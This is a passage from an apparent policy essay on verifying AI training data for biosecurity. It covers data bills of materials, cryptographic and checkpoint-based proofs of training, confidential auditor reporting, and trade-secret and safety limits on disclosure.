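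A data bill of materials is closer to what an investigator would need. Manufacturers have long listed the parts in a product, and software companies now list the components of a program, partly because an American executive order required such lists for government purchases. *Blockchain-Enabled Accountability in Data Supply Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to datasets. It proposes that each record identify at least the dataset and its version, the datasets it came from, its licence, every operation performed on it, and who was responsible.

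In their example, a research institute buys a dataset, a researcher cuts it down and publishes the result, and an outsider then finds an error. The records let the institute trace the error back to the original supplier. A publisher that recognised an article's danger only after selling it could use the same kind of records to find out who had received the article and warn them.

Liu and colleagues keep the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite, while the data stays with its owners. Their prototype slowed to about one new record a second. At that speed, separate records for 40,000 articles would take 11 hours, but the 410 million web documents in O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus would take 13 years. Firms could avoid this delay by making one record for a whole archive, with a single hash that covers every item. A blockchain would protect a record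 from later changes, but it would not stop a firm from entering false information.

Firms also have to choose to use these formats. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study of models on the sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% had a model card, a much simpler document that describes a finished model.

### Proving what the developer used

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for a developer to prove which data produced a model. The developer keeps its data, its code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training, called checkpoints, and commits to these records with hashes so that it can't swap them later. An inspector picks a stretch of training between two checkpoints, repeats it with the stated data, and checks whether the result matches the second checkpoint. Training involves random choices, such as the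 order of the documents, so the developer must fix the source of randomness in advance. Otherwise it could try many versions until one supported a false account of the training data.

Repeating all of the training would cost as much as the original run, so the inspector takes a sample. If *m* of *n* stretches used undeclared data and the inspector repeats *k* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false stretch is roughly

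1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*.

If ten of 1,000 stretches of training are recorded falsely, checking 50 stretches at random has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of catching at least one of the false ones. The checks would cost 5% as much as the original training, and for a leading model that 5% could be millions of dollars.

Another test takes less computation and works because models briefly memorize recent training data. A checkpoint should do unusually well on the documents used just before it was saved. If it doesn't do so on the documents the developer listed for that stretch, the developer probably never used them. This test works best for catching developers that list data they did not use, but the greater worry for biosecurity is data left off the list. A few thousand unlisted virology articles spread over a long run would change each checkpoint only slightly. An inspector might attribute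 the discrepancy to hardware, since different chips give slightly different results for the same calculation.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) controlled the rounding of numbers so that different types of Nvidia chip produced identical results, for models of up to about 117 million parameters. When results should match exactly, an inspector can't dismiss a small discrepancy as noise. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) used cryptography to prove that training had followed the stated steps without revealing the data. Their method took about 15 minutes per training step for a 10-million-parameter image model. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and leading language models are thousands of times larger.

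This kind of proof works only if the developer keeps the records and lets an inspector use them. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that regulators could use it to check whether a developer had trained on an illicitly obtained dangerous dataset, but such a developer would have strong reason not to keep records. Even an honest proof could miss the original source of the data. If a model were trained on synthetic rewrites of virology papers, the proof would list only the rewrites.

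The fifth premise is therefore false for now if it means that outsiders can verify all of a leading model's training data. Letting them check only the data a developer bought is much more achievable.

### Reporting to an auditor

Hausenloy and colleagues propose requiring large developers and data vendors to report their datasets confidentially to a government auditor. The reports would cover the data's size, sources and composition, and how the developer had filtered it. An auditor could see the item list, hazard labels and filtering log from the earlier example without the developer having to publish them.

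Having both sides report is particularly useful because an auditor can compare the two reports. If the publisher reports selling 40,000 virology articles and the developer reports no scientific licences, the auditor knows that one of them is wrong. This is probably the best argument for the weak conclusion, because a sale leaves evidence outside the developer's control. However, the check works only for licensed data, since a crawled page has no seller to file a matching report, and two parties that wanted to hide a sale could both leave it out.

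Confidential reporting has its own drawbacks. Governments would need staff who understand both AI training and biology, and the AI Office's evaluation unit is small for its current workload. A leak from the auditor could expose several developers' data at once. Outside researchers could not check the reports for errors, and the public would have to trust the auditor to do its job.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

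Developers object to publication mainly on commercial grounds. According to Popular AI, xAI argues that competitors could use even an incomplete list of its sources to work out which data to gather. California's lawyers answer that the company has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. The objection seems weak for sellers' names, since publishers and developers already announce many of their deals. It is stronger for the proportions of different data in a corpus and the design of its filters, which competitors could copy. If developers instead reported this information confidentially, they would mainly have to worry about leaks.

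Safety is another reason to keep some of the records private. The 300 hazard labels and the log of the 240 removed articles would help an attacker, as would a seller's list of withheld articles. The virology journal's name would not, since anyone in the field could name it. The developers of ESM3-open and Evo 2 disclosed the broad categories of data they left out, which is less risky because a category like "viruses that infect animals and plants" is too general to guide anyone.

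Developers could reasonably publish sellers' names, archive titles and item counts, and give article lists, labels and filtering logs only to the auditor. The Commission could make the public part of this change by adding a few fields to the licensed data section of its template, which it has said it will review where necessary. The AI Act's explanatory text gives "large private or public databases" as an example of what a summary might list. A virology archive would be too small to qualify, so the new fields would have to apply to biological data of any size.
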